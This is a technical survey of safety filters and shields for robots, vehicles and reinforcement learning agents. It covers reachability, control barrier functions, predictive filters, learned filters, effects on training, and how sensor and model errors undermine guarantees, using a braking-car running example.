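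Computing $V$ is difficult because the solver stores it on a grid, and each added state variable multiplies the number of grid points. Wang and colleagues use a small race car with five state variables, which are its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. Their grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. A sixth variable with 50 points would raise the total to about 8 billion, and a ten-variable drone model with 50 points per variable would need about $10^{17}$. Finer grids also force the solver to take smaller time steps. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware.

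Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split a large system into small subsystems that share some variables. For certain systems this gives the exact answer, and researchers have used it on a ten-variable model of a drone near hover. For other systems, researchers treat a shared variable as a disturbance, which keeps the result safe but shrinks the recoverable set.

### Control barrier functions

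A switching filter does nothing until $h$ is nearly zero. A control barrier function filter instead limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \geq -\gamma h,$$

where the gain $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. If $h$ starts positive and obeys this condition, it stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$ and never reaches zero. In each cycle, the filter looks for the permitted command nearest to the planner's:

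$$\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{plan}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \geq -\gamma h(x),$$

with $u$ inside the machine's limits. For many vehicles and robots the command enters the equations of motion linearly. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time.

For the car, $\dot h = -v(1 + u/b)$, so the condition becomes

$$u \leq b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

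At a gap of 50 metres with $\gamma = 1$, this gives $u \leq 5(10/20 - 1) = -2.5$. The planner proposes 0, so the filter overrides it and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the car approaches from farther away, the filter first acts at a gap of 60 metres, where $h = v = 20$ and the limit is 0. Braking then builds up to about 3 metres per second squared after one second and about 4 after two. The first override would come later, at 44 metres, with $\gamma = 5$, and earlier, at 80 metres, with $\gamma = 0.5$.

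Engineers call such corrections "minimally invasive" because they are the smallest that satisfy the condition. This property is weaker than the minimal interference that Alshiekh and colleagues require of discrete shields. Holding speed at 50 metres is safe for another half second, so a discrete shield would allow it, but the barrier filter blocks it because the condition on $\dot h$ is stricter than safety requires.

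A barrier function is valid if every state with $h \geq 0$ has an available command that satisfies the condition. The car's $h$ qualifies, since full braking gives $\dot h = 0$. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that a barrier function is easier to obtain than a reachability solution but generally covers a smaller set, and that a reachability value function can also serve as a barrier function. In the car example, both filters use the same function and the same recoverable set. Only their rules for intervening differ, which is why one brakes hard at 40 metres and the other brakes gently from 60.

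### What the planner experiences

A switching filter suits a planner that brakes late but still stops in time. If the planner holds speed until the remaining distance is 45 metres and then brakes fully, the car stops 5 metres short. The switching filter never overrides this plan, whereas the barrier filter with gain 1 starts overriding it at 60 metres.

If the planner keeps steering towards the obstacle, the switching filter takes all control from it in a single cycle. Wang and colleagues warn that a planner which repeatedly drives a machine towards the boundary can make the commands switch rapidly between planner and backup. On their race car, the jumps can be large because the safest acceleration is full throttle or full braking, and the safest turning command is at one of its two limits.

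A barrier filter changes the command gradually and can leave much of it intact. For a robot with several motors, it mainly removes the part of the motion that could violate the safety condition. The planner's commands therefore take only partial effect, and this lasts for a longer stretch of the drive. If the planner does not account for this, the vehicle or robot may end up in states that were not in the plan.

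### Predictive filters

A predictive filter searches for a complete escape plan that begins as closely as possible to the planner's command. With $N$ steps, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{plan}}\|^2$$

subject to the equations of motion and the command limits, with every state along the way in the safe set and the last one in a terminal safe set. The terminal set contains states that a simple controller can keep safe indefinitely. The filter executes only $u_0$, stores the rest and repeats the search in the next cycle. If a later search fails, the stored commands still lead to the terminal set. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the method to racing, where excess caution costs speed.

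For the car, the terminal set can be standstill in front of the obstacle. A plan that holds speed for one cycle and then brakes fully takes 41 cycles and 42 metres, so the filter passes the planner's command when the obstacle is 50 metres away. At 41 metres, there is too little room for that plan, and the filter must change the command. A Simplex filter would brake fully there, but the predictive filter brakes at only about 2.5 metres per second squared for this cycle, because full braking from the next cycle on will still stop the car in time.

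The plan must be long enough to reach the terminal set. The brakes can slow the car by 15 metres per second in three seconds, so a filter that plans only three seconds ahead finds no plan for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, even if the obstacle is a kilometre away. A larger terminal set allows a shorter plan, and a single step is enough if it contains the whole recoverable set.

In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan get the escape plan from the planner. Their filter requests a sequence of future control rules and computes every state the sequence could produce under bounded disturbances. If all of those states end up in a region that the backup controller can keep safe, the filter executes the first step and stores the rest. If a later proposal fails this test, the filter executes the stored steps and then hands over to the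 backup controller, which keeps control unless the designers add a rule for returning it. A larger backup region takes more preparation but makes acceptable plans easier to find during operation.

Other filters avoid the search by simulating one fixed backup manoeuvre. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of these by the set of states in which each leaves the planner's commands unchanged. One, the backup barrier function, applies barrier conditions along the simulated manoeuvre, so its corrections are gradual. Wang and colleagues test the backup barrier function on their race car, whose rules require a speed of at least 0.1 metres per second, so it cannot stop. Their backup manoeuvre slows the car to nearly that speed while steering it away from the edge of the track, and the filter simulates five seconds of this manoeuvre.

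| Mechanism | Needed in advance | Work per cycle | Overrides | Main cause of excess caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switching | A backup controller and a region it can keep safe | One prediction, or a simulation of the backup | Late and abrupt | A weak backup controller |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability with switching | Equations of motion, limits on commands and disturbances, and a large grid computation | Looking up a stored value | Late and abrupt | Pessimistic bounds on disturbances |
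| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid barrier function | A small optimisation | Early and gradual | A low gain, or a barrier that covers too small a set |
| Predictive filter | Equations of motion and a terminal safe set | An optimisation over a whole plan | Late, but partial where possible | A short plan or a small terminal set |

### When the optimisation has no solution

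By definition, a valid barrier function always leaves the filter at least one command to send. However, many methods for constructing barrier functions ignore actuator limits, so the functions they produce may not be valid on a real machine.

Suppose an engineer uses the distance $d$ itself as the barrier. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the command. The usual remedy, a high-order barrier function, brings in the second derivative. With both gains equal to 1, it requires $\ddot d + 2\dot d + d \geq 0$, which for the car means

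$$u \leq d - 2v.$$

At 50 metres this allows any acceleration up to 10 metres per second squared. The filter first restrains the planner at 40 metres, where full braking is already necessary, but it applies only gentle braking at first. About 0.36 seconds later, the car is 33 metres from the obstacle at 19 metres per second, and the formula requires harder braking than the car can deliver. The car now needs 36 metres to stop, so even with full braking it hits the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second. When Wang and colleagues applied a high-order barrier to their race car, the barrier's supposedly safe set likewise contained many states outside the largest recoverable set.

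*Braking within Barriers* (2025) also points out that an arbitrary constraint function may not be a valid barrier for a vehicle with limited inputs. It therefore uses the backup method, which finds a smaller set of states that the vehicle can stay in.

An obstacle that appears too late causes the same failure even with a valid barrier. If it appears at 35 metres, $h$ is $-5$ and the filter requires braking at 6.25 metres per second squared. Conditions can also conflict, for example when one keeps the machine away from an obstacle and another drives it towards a target. Designers often add a slack variable, which lets the solver violate a condition in exchange for a penalty. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that this makes the problem solvable again but removes the guarantee that the solution is safe.

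Safety margins can make it harder for the solver to find a solution. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), extra margins for unknown parameters increase the control effort the filter requires, and the main result assumes that a solution exists at every step. A practical filter therefore needs a fallback for cycles in which the solver finds no solution, which for the car is full braking.

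### What sampling does to the proof

The barrier proof assumes the command can change continuously. In practice, the actuators hold each command until the next cycle. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) stresses that meeting the condition only at the sampling instants does not guarantee safety.

If the car is 41 metres from the obstacle, so that $h = 1$, and the gain is 20, the limit is $u \leq 5(20/20 - 1) = 0$, and the filter lets the planner hold speed. If the filter updated continuously, it would tighten the limit immediately. If it updates every tenth of a second, the car is 39 metres away before the filter acts again, and it needs 40 metres to stop. At the earlier gain of 1, this problem doesn't arise for a planner that holds speed, because $h$ then loses at most about a tenth of its value per cycle.

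Even with a low gain, the shield can fail when the car stands still, because $\dot h$ is then zero whatever the command, and the condition permits everything. A car standing one centimetre from the obstacle could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for a whole cycle and move 1.5 centimetres, far enough to hit it. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a fast enough sampling rate can keep a system safe with an adjusted controller, but the proof assumes that the command always has some minimum influence on $h$ at the boundary. For the car, that influence is proportional to speed, so it is zero at standstill.

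The shield can add a margin for the largest change that can occur between samples, as *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* does, or it can predict $h$ at the next sample and check that value. Checking only the predicted value can miss a violation between samples. For example, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second and could pass through a thin wall between two safe positions. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) therefore adds a buffer to the predicted value, which extends the guarantee to all times. The backup controller can also change its command only once per cycle, so *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) recomputes the recoverable set with that limit.

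### Learned filters

Grid computations are practical only up to about six variables, and building a barrier by hand takes skill and works only for suitable systems, so researchers also train neural networks to approximate the recoverable set. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains networks offline for robots that meet new obstacles as they move. One of his methods handles systems with up to 13 variables.

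His design protects part of the guarantee. The network learns a correction that is never negative, and the filter subtracts it from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle to get $V$. A car that is already touching a detected obstacle can therefore never count as safe, whatever the network outputs. But the network can still make the correction too small. At 20 metres per second, the correction for the car should be 40 metres. If the network outputs 35, a car 38 metres from an obstacle appears to have 3 metres to spare when it can no longer stop in time.

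A learned set lacks the guarantee that every state in it has a command that keeps the machine in the set, because the network is trained on a finite number of examples. The safety proof uses this guarantee at every step, so Derajić calls his learned functions barrier "candidates".

Some safety rules have no formula. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The planner was a diffusion policy, a network that imitates human demonstrations by turning random noise into a sequence of movements. The filter worked in a latent space, a compressed description that a network learns from camera images. Its only safety labels recorded whether an image showed a spill.

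Such labels tend to produce a function that is flat almost everywhere and drops steeply at the point of failure, which gives a barrier filter little warning. Nakamura and colleagues penalized steep slopes during training, which cut the largest jumps by 86% in a simulated driving task. They also trained the filter on both the planner's typical movements and cautious ones, since it would have to evaluate both. The filter evaluates 7,600 candidate commands in about 10 milliseconds and picks the permitted one closest to the planner's. If none is permitted, it uses a learned backup policy.

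In the driving simulation, the unfiltered planner avoided collisions in 41% of runs. A switching filter and the barrier filter both raised this to 100%, but the barrier filter's average override was 45% smaller. The robot arm had 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter on the robot arm | Spilled | Stalled | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
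| Barrier, without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but left the success rate at 38%. From the two starting positions where the unfiltered planner usually spilled, at least 90% of the filtered runs stalled, and the arm never lifted the bag. The smooth barrier filter could steer the arm towards a safer grasp. Nakamura and colleagues state that they cannot give a formal guarantee because they rely on learned components, so the evidence for safety is statistical. Zero spills in 60 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%, even for the same mix of starting positions.

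Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, found that barrier filters can also worsen the planner's performance. They used diffusion policies too, but for robots working next to people. When a barrier filter pushed the arm away from a person's hand, the arm often ended up in positions that were missing from the demonstrations, and the planner had trouble recovering.

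Path-consistent braking is an alternative that may slow or stop the robot but never changes its path. It turns the planner's next few actions into a smooth trajectory. In each safety step, it adds a braking maneuver along the same path and computes all the space that the robot and the person could occupy before the robot stops. If the result meets the contact rules, the robot continues. Otherwise, the robot executes the last braking maneuver that passed the test. The planner receives no direct speed readings, so slowing down does not give it unfamiliar inputs.

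In a task where the robot sorted blocks while a person reached for others, it succeeded in 80% of runs with path-consistent braking and 43% with a barrier filter. Each safety step took an average of 0.20 milliseconds with braking and 0.64 with the barrier filter. Across all the real-robot tests, the planners broke the safety rules 56% of the time without a filter and never with the braking filter. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 69% of runs using braking with no contact allowed and 4% using the barrier filter.

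The two experiments favour different filters, probably because the dangers differed. A robot that waits for a person's hand to move away can usually carry on, but waiting doesn't help with a bag that will spill when lifted, because it is just as likely to spill a minute later. Römer and colleagues say their method is designed for moving obstacles and that static ones would require the robot to replan.

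The filters also differ in what they guarantee. In path-consistent braking, only the planner is learned. The filter calculates the possible positions from explicit models, so its safety proof holds as long as measurement errors, delays, tracking errors and the person's speed and acceleration stay within the assumed bounds.

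## What does a shield do to reinforcement learning?

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Many algorithms do this by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This $\gamma$ is different from the barrier gain, which has the same symbol.

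In the robot experiments by Nakamura, Römer and their colleagues, the planner had finished training before it ran with a filter. A shield can also be active during training, so that the agent doesn't crash while it learns. The shield then affects what the agent learns, because it limits which actions the agent can try and which states it sees.

### Learning with fewer actions

A list-giving shield removes the unsafe actions from each state, leaving another MDP with the same probabilities and rewards for the remaining actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. The same argument applies to a correcting shield, because the plant and the shield together form an MDP in which a blocked action has the effects of its replacement.

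For this to work, the shield's rule has to stay fixed during training. The shield may pick replacement actions at random, but only with constant probabilities. A shield breaks this condition if it tightens or relaxes its threshold as the agent improves, or if it adds rules as it discovers obstacles.

The agent also has to observe any memory that the shield uses. In the water tank, the shield tracks how much longer the valve must hold its setting. If the agent observes only the water level and the valve's position, "open" sometimes opens the valve at 50 litres and sometimes doesn't, and nothing in its observations explains the difference. Adding the remaining time to those observations makes the problem an MDP again.

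Even then, the result only preserves any guarantee the algorithm already had. Deep reinforcement learning, which stores its estimates in a neural network, often has none. The agent also converges only to the best policy the shield permits, so if the shield blocks some safe actions, a better safe policy may exist.

### Which action gets the credit

With a correcting shield, the agent may propose one action while the plant carries out another. Suppose a delivery drone proposes "north", towards a building, and the shield replaces it with "west", which is worth 8 in future reward. The agent then has to decide what to record about "north", which was not carried out.

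In one of the two options Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the agent gives "north" the reward that "west" earned. Its estimates for both actions then settle at 8, so it has no reason to prefer either. This is harmless while the shield turns every "north" into "west", but without the shield, an agent that breaks ties at random would fly into the building half the time.

The agent can instead give the proposed action a penalty, such as −10. It then learns to prefer "west" without crashing, but only in states where it has proposed the unsafe action. In other states, its estimate for "north" is still a guess, and an agent that continues to explore will sometimes propose "north" anyway. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

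In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action that the shield chose. The measurements support this only in part. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four kinds of record on a simulated drone that had to hover in place. They averaged the results over five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each:

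| What the agent records after an override | If the shield substitutes a random safe action | If the shield substitutes the nearest safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, with the replacement's reward | Baseline | Baseline, with a much lower reward than for random substitutes |
| Proposed action, with the replacement's reward minus a penalty | Highest reward, fewest overrides | Highest reward, fewest overrides |
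| Executed action, with its own reward | Worse than baseline | Better than baseline |
| Executed action and penalized proposal, as two records | Worse than baseline | Better than baseline |

Crediting the executed action can cause trouble for "on-policy" algorithms, which assume that the current policy chose every recorded action. An override breaks that assumption. "Off-policy" algorithms can learn from actions that something else chose.

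Penalizing unsafe actions doesn't always help, though. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. The robot found the best route only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones.

### From the first experiments to MiniGrid

That grid was one of several small tests in 2017. In another, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all rule violations and made no difference to learning performance. Part of the speed-up in the grid tests came from extra updates. When an agent's three ranked actions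 are all unsafe, it can learn about all three and the shield's replacement in a single step.

These tests required custom software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) connects a shield generator to the standard Python tools for reinforcement learning. It also extends MiniGrid, a popular set of grid worlds, with slippery tiles and opponents, and generates the shield's model automatically from the grid. The paper compares training with and without a list-giving shield in two worlds, averaging over five runs for each setting.

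In the first world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of sliding in the direction of a tile's tilt. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With the shield's risk threshold at either 0.01 or 0.001, the agent reached a high reward early and had few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

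In the second world, an opponent patrolled the route to the goal, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, and its reward stayed low.

The shielded agents had a large advantage in these tests because their shield came from an exact model of the world, which the other agents lacked. The hard part of the second task is avoiding the opponent, and the shield could already do that before training began. The experiments therefore show how much a good model helps, but they don't test shielding with a poor one.

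### Planning the recovery

A shield can also slow learning if its overrides ignore the task. Model predictive shielding, for example, simulates a backup controller in each cycle, as the implicit Simplex filter does. Its usual override is to brake. If an obstacle blocks a robot's path to its goal, the shield stops the robot in front of it, the policy proposes going forward again, and the shield stops the robot again.

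Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the braking with a short search for a useful way out. When the shield blocks a command, a search algorithm looks for the sequence of $n+1$ actions that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i R(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

where $R$ is the reward for each step. Every state along the way must be one from which the backup controller could still recover. The shield executes the first action and repeats the process in the next cycle. If the search finds nothing, the backup controller acts as before, so a failed search doesn't endanger the machine.

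The last term is the learning agent's estimate of what happens after the plan ends. With it, a five-step search can pick the side of an obstacle that leads to a better route later. The agent also learns from the search. When its proposal is blocked, it records a large penalty for that proposal and the actual outcome of the action the search chose instead.

Banerjee and colleagues measure the cost of an override by its "recovery regret", the difference between the best total reward achievable from the current state and the best still achievable after the recovery action. They prove that, with enough search, this is at most

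$$2B\gamma^n,$$

where $B$ is the largest error in the agent's $Q$ among the states it could reach in $n$ steps. The search calculates the rewards within the plan exactly, so the only error is in the estimate at the end, which discounting shrinks by $\gamma^n$. The factor of 2 appears because $Q$ may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one.

The bound falls exponentially with depth, but slowly if $\gamma$ is close to 1. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, a five-step search reduces it by only 5%, so the accuracy of $Q$ matters more than a few extra steps. The experiments partly fit this. A one-step search did much worse than a five-step one, while a nine-step search learned faster than the five-step one but ended at the same performance.

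The tests covered 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. In the hardest task, the robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls around the goal. Ordinary model predictive shielding pushed the robot back out whenever it tried to enter, and most runs never got past the first wall. With the search, the robot learned to pass both. For the eight tasks with moving obstacles, Banerjee and colleagues report an average of 24.7 overrides per episode with the search and 124.1 without it, but their figures for the individual tasks average about 21 and 90.

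The method needs an exact, deterministic model of the plant. Each search also took 0.4 seconds on average in unoptimized code. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 8 metres in that time, so a fast vehicle would need a much quicker search.

### Does the agent come to depend on the shield?

An agent trained with a shield may not learn to avoid danger on its own. The clearest evidence comes from the *Snake* experiments of Könighofer and colleagues. They trained agents with a reward that encouraged cutting off the opponent's snake, then had each play 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield outperformed all those trained with one, including those that had received −100 for every blocked action. This is possibly because the shield blocks moves that could lead to a collision later, whereas an unshielded agent is punished for the move that actually causes the collision,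 which is easier to learn from.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) suddenly switched off a shield and also found that the agents had relied on it too heavily. The agents retained some good decisions but still had to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. Carr and colleagues also tried phasing the shield out gradually instead. They had in mind overly cautious shields, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous.

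The simplest response is to leave the shield on. With a shield active, the *Snake* agents never lost a game through a collision, however reckless they had become. But this makes the shield the only protection. A planner that never learned caution is more likely to propose a dangerous command, and the shield may let it through if it receives a wrong position.

Another response to dependence on the shield is to teach the agent caution during training. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) uses a barrier function both to correct the agent's actions and to reward it for choosing safer ones. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a runtime filter, so dependence is avoidable for at least some tasks. However, removing the filter gives up the proof of safety, because a successful demonstration doesn't guarantee that the robot is safe in every state.

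Falling override counts are weaker evidence that an agent has learned caution. Penalties reduced overrides in the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, and overrides fell during training with dynamic model predictive shielding, but both groups counted them with the shield active. An agent that needs few overrides could still crash often without them, because a single missing override may be enough to cause a crash. The *Snake* experiments tested this directly by removing the shield.

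### Does the shield bias the data and the performance?

A shield changes the data that an agent learns from. When the car is 50 metres from an obstacle, the barrier filter with gain 1 permits accelerations up to −2.5 metres per second squared. If an exploring agent proposes accelerations spread evenly between −5 and 3, the filter changes 69% of them to exactly −2.5. The agent then has plenty of data about that command but little about harder braking.

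Krasowski and colleagues describe this effect for any shield that substitutes the nearest safe action. A shield that always substitutes the same backup action causes a similar imbalance. A shield that substitutes a random safe action spreads the extra attempts evenly, and one that gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from makes no corrections. With every type of shield, the agent gets no experience of the states the shield keeps it out of. Könighofer and colleagues note that such experience can help an agent generalize.

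A filter can also change where the machine ends up. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that adding a barrier filter to a stable controller can make a system circle endlessly or come to rest in the wrong place. For example, the filter may cancel the controller's push towards the goal, so that a robot stops safely in front of an obstacle but never reaches the goal.

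Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that shielding need not reduce the reward that an agent can eventually achieve. They assume a perfect filter, which passes every action that keeps the plant in the recoverable set and replaces every other action with a safe one. Any safe policy runs through this filter unchanged, so the best filtered policy earns at least as much reward as the best safe policy. It can't earn more, because the filter outputs only safe actions. The two policies therefore earn the same reward, provided that the same filter stays on after training.

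Approximate filters were tested on a simulated car with two tasks: reaching a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. A filter that simulated braking to a stop allowed no violations during training in any of the five runs per task. A learned filter without that simulation allowed some, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. In both tasks, the filtered agents ended with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, the agent with the braking filter also learned much faster, probably because an unfiltered agent that tries to go faster keeps hitting the wall.

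The proof doesn't establish how a filter affects the speed of learning. It also doesn't cover filters that block safe actions, as many barrier filters do, including the one on the car above, or planners trained without the filter, such as those in the robot experiments by Römer and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tune the controller and the filter together, which removed some of the unwanted resting places in their obstacle-avoidance tests.

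The best safe policy can also earn less reward than a risky one, and an overly strict risk limit widens the gap. Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone in a grid where the wind had a 5% chance of blowing it off course. With a risk limit of zero, the drone flew all the way around a building and earned less reward. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. It learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with the zero limit.

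### Comparison with penalty and Lagrangian methods

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses no shield and makes violations costly instead. A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty automatically rather than keeping it fixed. If $J_R$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_C$ its expected total cost from violations and $d$ the permitted cost, the method looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \geq 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

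The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the cost exceeds $d$ and falls while the cost is below $d$. The engineer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but this method cannot make training safe, because $\lambda$ rises only after the agent has committed violations.

Banerjee and colleagues compared their shields with three such methods. These are the results after training for the task with two thick rotating walls, for a robot that can accelerate in any direction:

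| Method | Overrides per episode | Violations per episode | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic model predictive shielding | 24.2 | None, by design | 13.0 |
| Model predictive shielding | 239.8 | None, by design | −0.9 |
| Fixed penalty | – | 0.0 | −4.1 |
| Lagrangian | – | 6.5 | −2.8 |
| Constrained policy optimization, which limits expected cost at each policy update | – | 2.9 | −17.4 |

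The agent with the fixed penalty did learn to avoid collisions here, but under harsh penalties it learned to stay away from the goal as well as the walls. The comparison again favours the shields, because they had an exact model and a working backup controller.

Penalty and Lagrangian methods need neither. Krasowski and colleagues see this as the main advantage of these methods and recommend them where unsafe actions cause no major damage, as in a simulator. Shielding is the better choice when a robot has to learn on real hardware and engineers have a model that covers everything the robot might do. Engineers can also combine the approaches, using a shield for the dangers they can model and a penalty for the rest.

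## How do planned, estimated and actual states drift apart, and what does a shield then do?

The examples so far mostly assumed that the shield's estimated state and its model of the plant were correct. On a real machine, both are always slightly wrong, and the planner's own record of events can be wrong too. These errors have six main causes.

Sensors can be noisy, biased or broken. Unlike noise, a bias persists from one reading to the next. In 2018, technicians fitted a Boeing 737 MAX with a sensor that was off by 21 degrees, and the error lasted throughout the next two flights. A broken unit can send values unrelated to what it should measure. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes a unit on an Airbus A330 that probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, for example an altitude as an angle.

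Dead reckoning accumulates errors because it calculates a position by adding up all the movement since a known starting point. The ATSB notes that the A330 measured nearly all its air data afresh each time, so a corrupted value had no lasting effect, whereas an error in the inertial position affected every later value. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the calculated position will be wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. Satellite positioning can correct this drift.

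A perception system can misclassify an object even if it measures the distance to it perfectly. If it labels a person crouching in the road as a plastic bag, the shield applies the wrong rule to an accurate distance.

Data can be out of date. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, allowing for a quarter-second delay and a 20-centimetre margin. If its map is old and omits a pallet in the aisle, a low-level controller that relies on the map will accept a command to drive straight at the pallet.

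The plant may not have carried out the planner's commands. Say a planner tells a drone to fly east at 2 metres per second for five seconds, and the shield replaces the last two seconds with "hover". A planner that doesn't account for the override calculates that the drone has flown 10 metres, when it has flown only about 6. If the next command is to turn north through a doorway, the drone heads for the wall. A shield with a correct position estimate will stop it again, so the drone stays safe but makes no progress. A robot can also execute a command partly, for example by closing its gripper without getting hold of the cup. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, point out that an early mistake in a long task can have no effect until the robot later touches an object.

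Finally, even if every reading is right, the shield's prediction can be wrong because its model doesn't match the real system, for example when the load is heavier than usual.

### The braking car with one error at a time

The car from the earlier examples shows how much these errors matter. As before, its planner holds a speed of 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and the shield brakes at 5 metres per second squared once the estimated gap falls to 40 metres. Without errors, and ignoring the length of the control cycle, the car stops just at the obstacle. Each row of the table changes one thing:

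| Error | Distance needed | Actual gap when the shield acts | Shortfall | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap over-read by 3 m | 40 m | 37 m | 3 m | 5.5 m/s |
| True speed 21 m/s, reading 20 | 44.1 m | 40 m | 4.1 m | 6.4 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.2 s late | 44 m | 40 m | 4 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Wet road allows only 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | 40 m | 26.7 m | 12.6 m/s |

A braking car with slightly too little room to stop can hit an obstacle surprisingly fast. If it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it is still moving at 5.5 metres per second when it is 3 metres from stopping.

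Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the 5% error in speed adds about 10% to the distance. The delay has the same effect wherever it occurs. If the brakes respond immediately but the gap reading is 0.2 seconds old, the reading is 4 metres too long, and the car again starts braking 4 metres late.

The wet road is by far the worst case. The shield could detect during braking that the car is slowing too gently, but it is already braking as hard as it can.

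With all four errors at once, the car needs 77.7 metres and has 37. The shortfall of 40.7 metres is larger than the sum of the separate shortfalls, because the higher speed also increases the distance added by the delay and the wet road.

### Missed and needless overrides

In every row of the table, the shield passes a command after which a collision is unavoidable. This is a missed override. The opposite mistake is a needless override, in which the shield replaces a command that would have left the plant able to stay safe.

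The same errors with the opposite sign cause needless overrides. If the shield under-reads the gap by 3 metres, it brakes at an actual gap of 43 metres, although a planner set to brake at 41 metres would have stopped the car in time. If the true speed is 19 metres per second, the car needs only 36.1 metres to stop, but the shield still brakes at 40. Adding a safety margin also causes needless overrides.

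A lasting bias is usually more dangerous than noise of the same size. If noise makes one distance reading 3 metres too long, the next reading a tenth of a second later will probably be lower, so the shield will brake after the car has covered another 2 metres. With a bias, every reading is too long, so checking more often doesn't help.

Needless overrides can be dangerous too. Full braking is a reasonable response to an obstacle, but on a motorway with no obstacle ahead, it could cause a rear-end collision. A sudden dive is dangerous for an aircraft unless the dive is necessary.

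### Adding known errors to a perfect filter

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) reports experiments from November 2026 that measured how accurate a shield needs to be. They used simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushed a bystander object more than 5 millimetres, exceeded a contact force of 200 newtons or tilted a carried object too far.

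The policies are random, so the same situation can produce different proposals. Each proposal covers half a second, and the robot executes the first half of it before asking for another. The filter works as follows:

1. It copies the exact state of the simulator and tries out the policy's first proposal in the copy.
2. If the proposal breaks no rule, the robot executes it.
3. Otherwise, the filter tries 15 more proposals and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
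4. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two simple fallback movements: lifting the arm, and lifting it away from the nearest bystander object. It uses one of these if that reduces the number of violations.

At this stage, the estimated state equals the actual state, and the model is the plant itself. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. For one policy on LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the share rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. That policy completed fewer tasks with the filter, 83% instead of 88%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62% to 81.5%.

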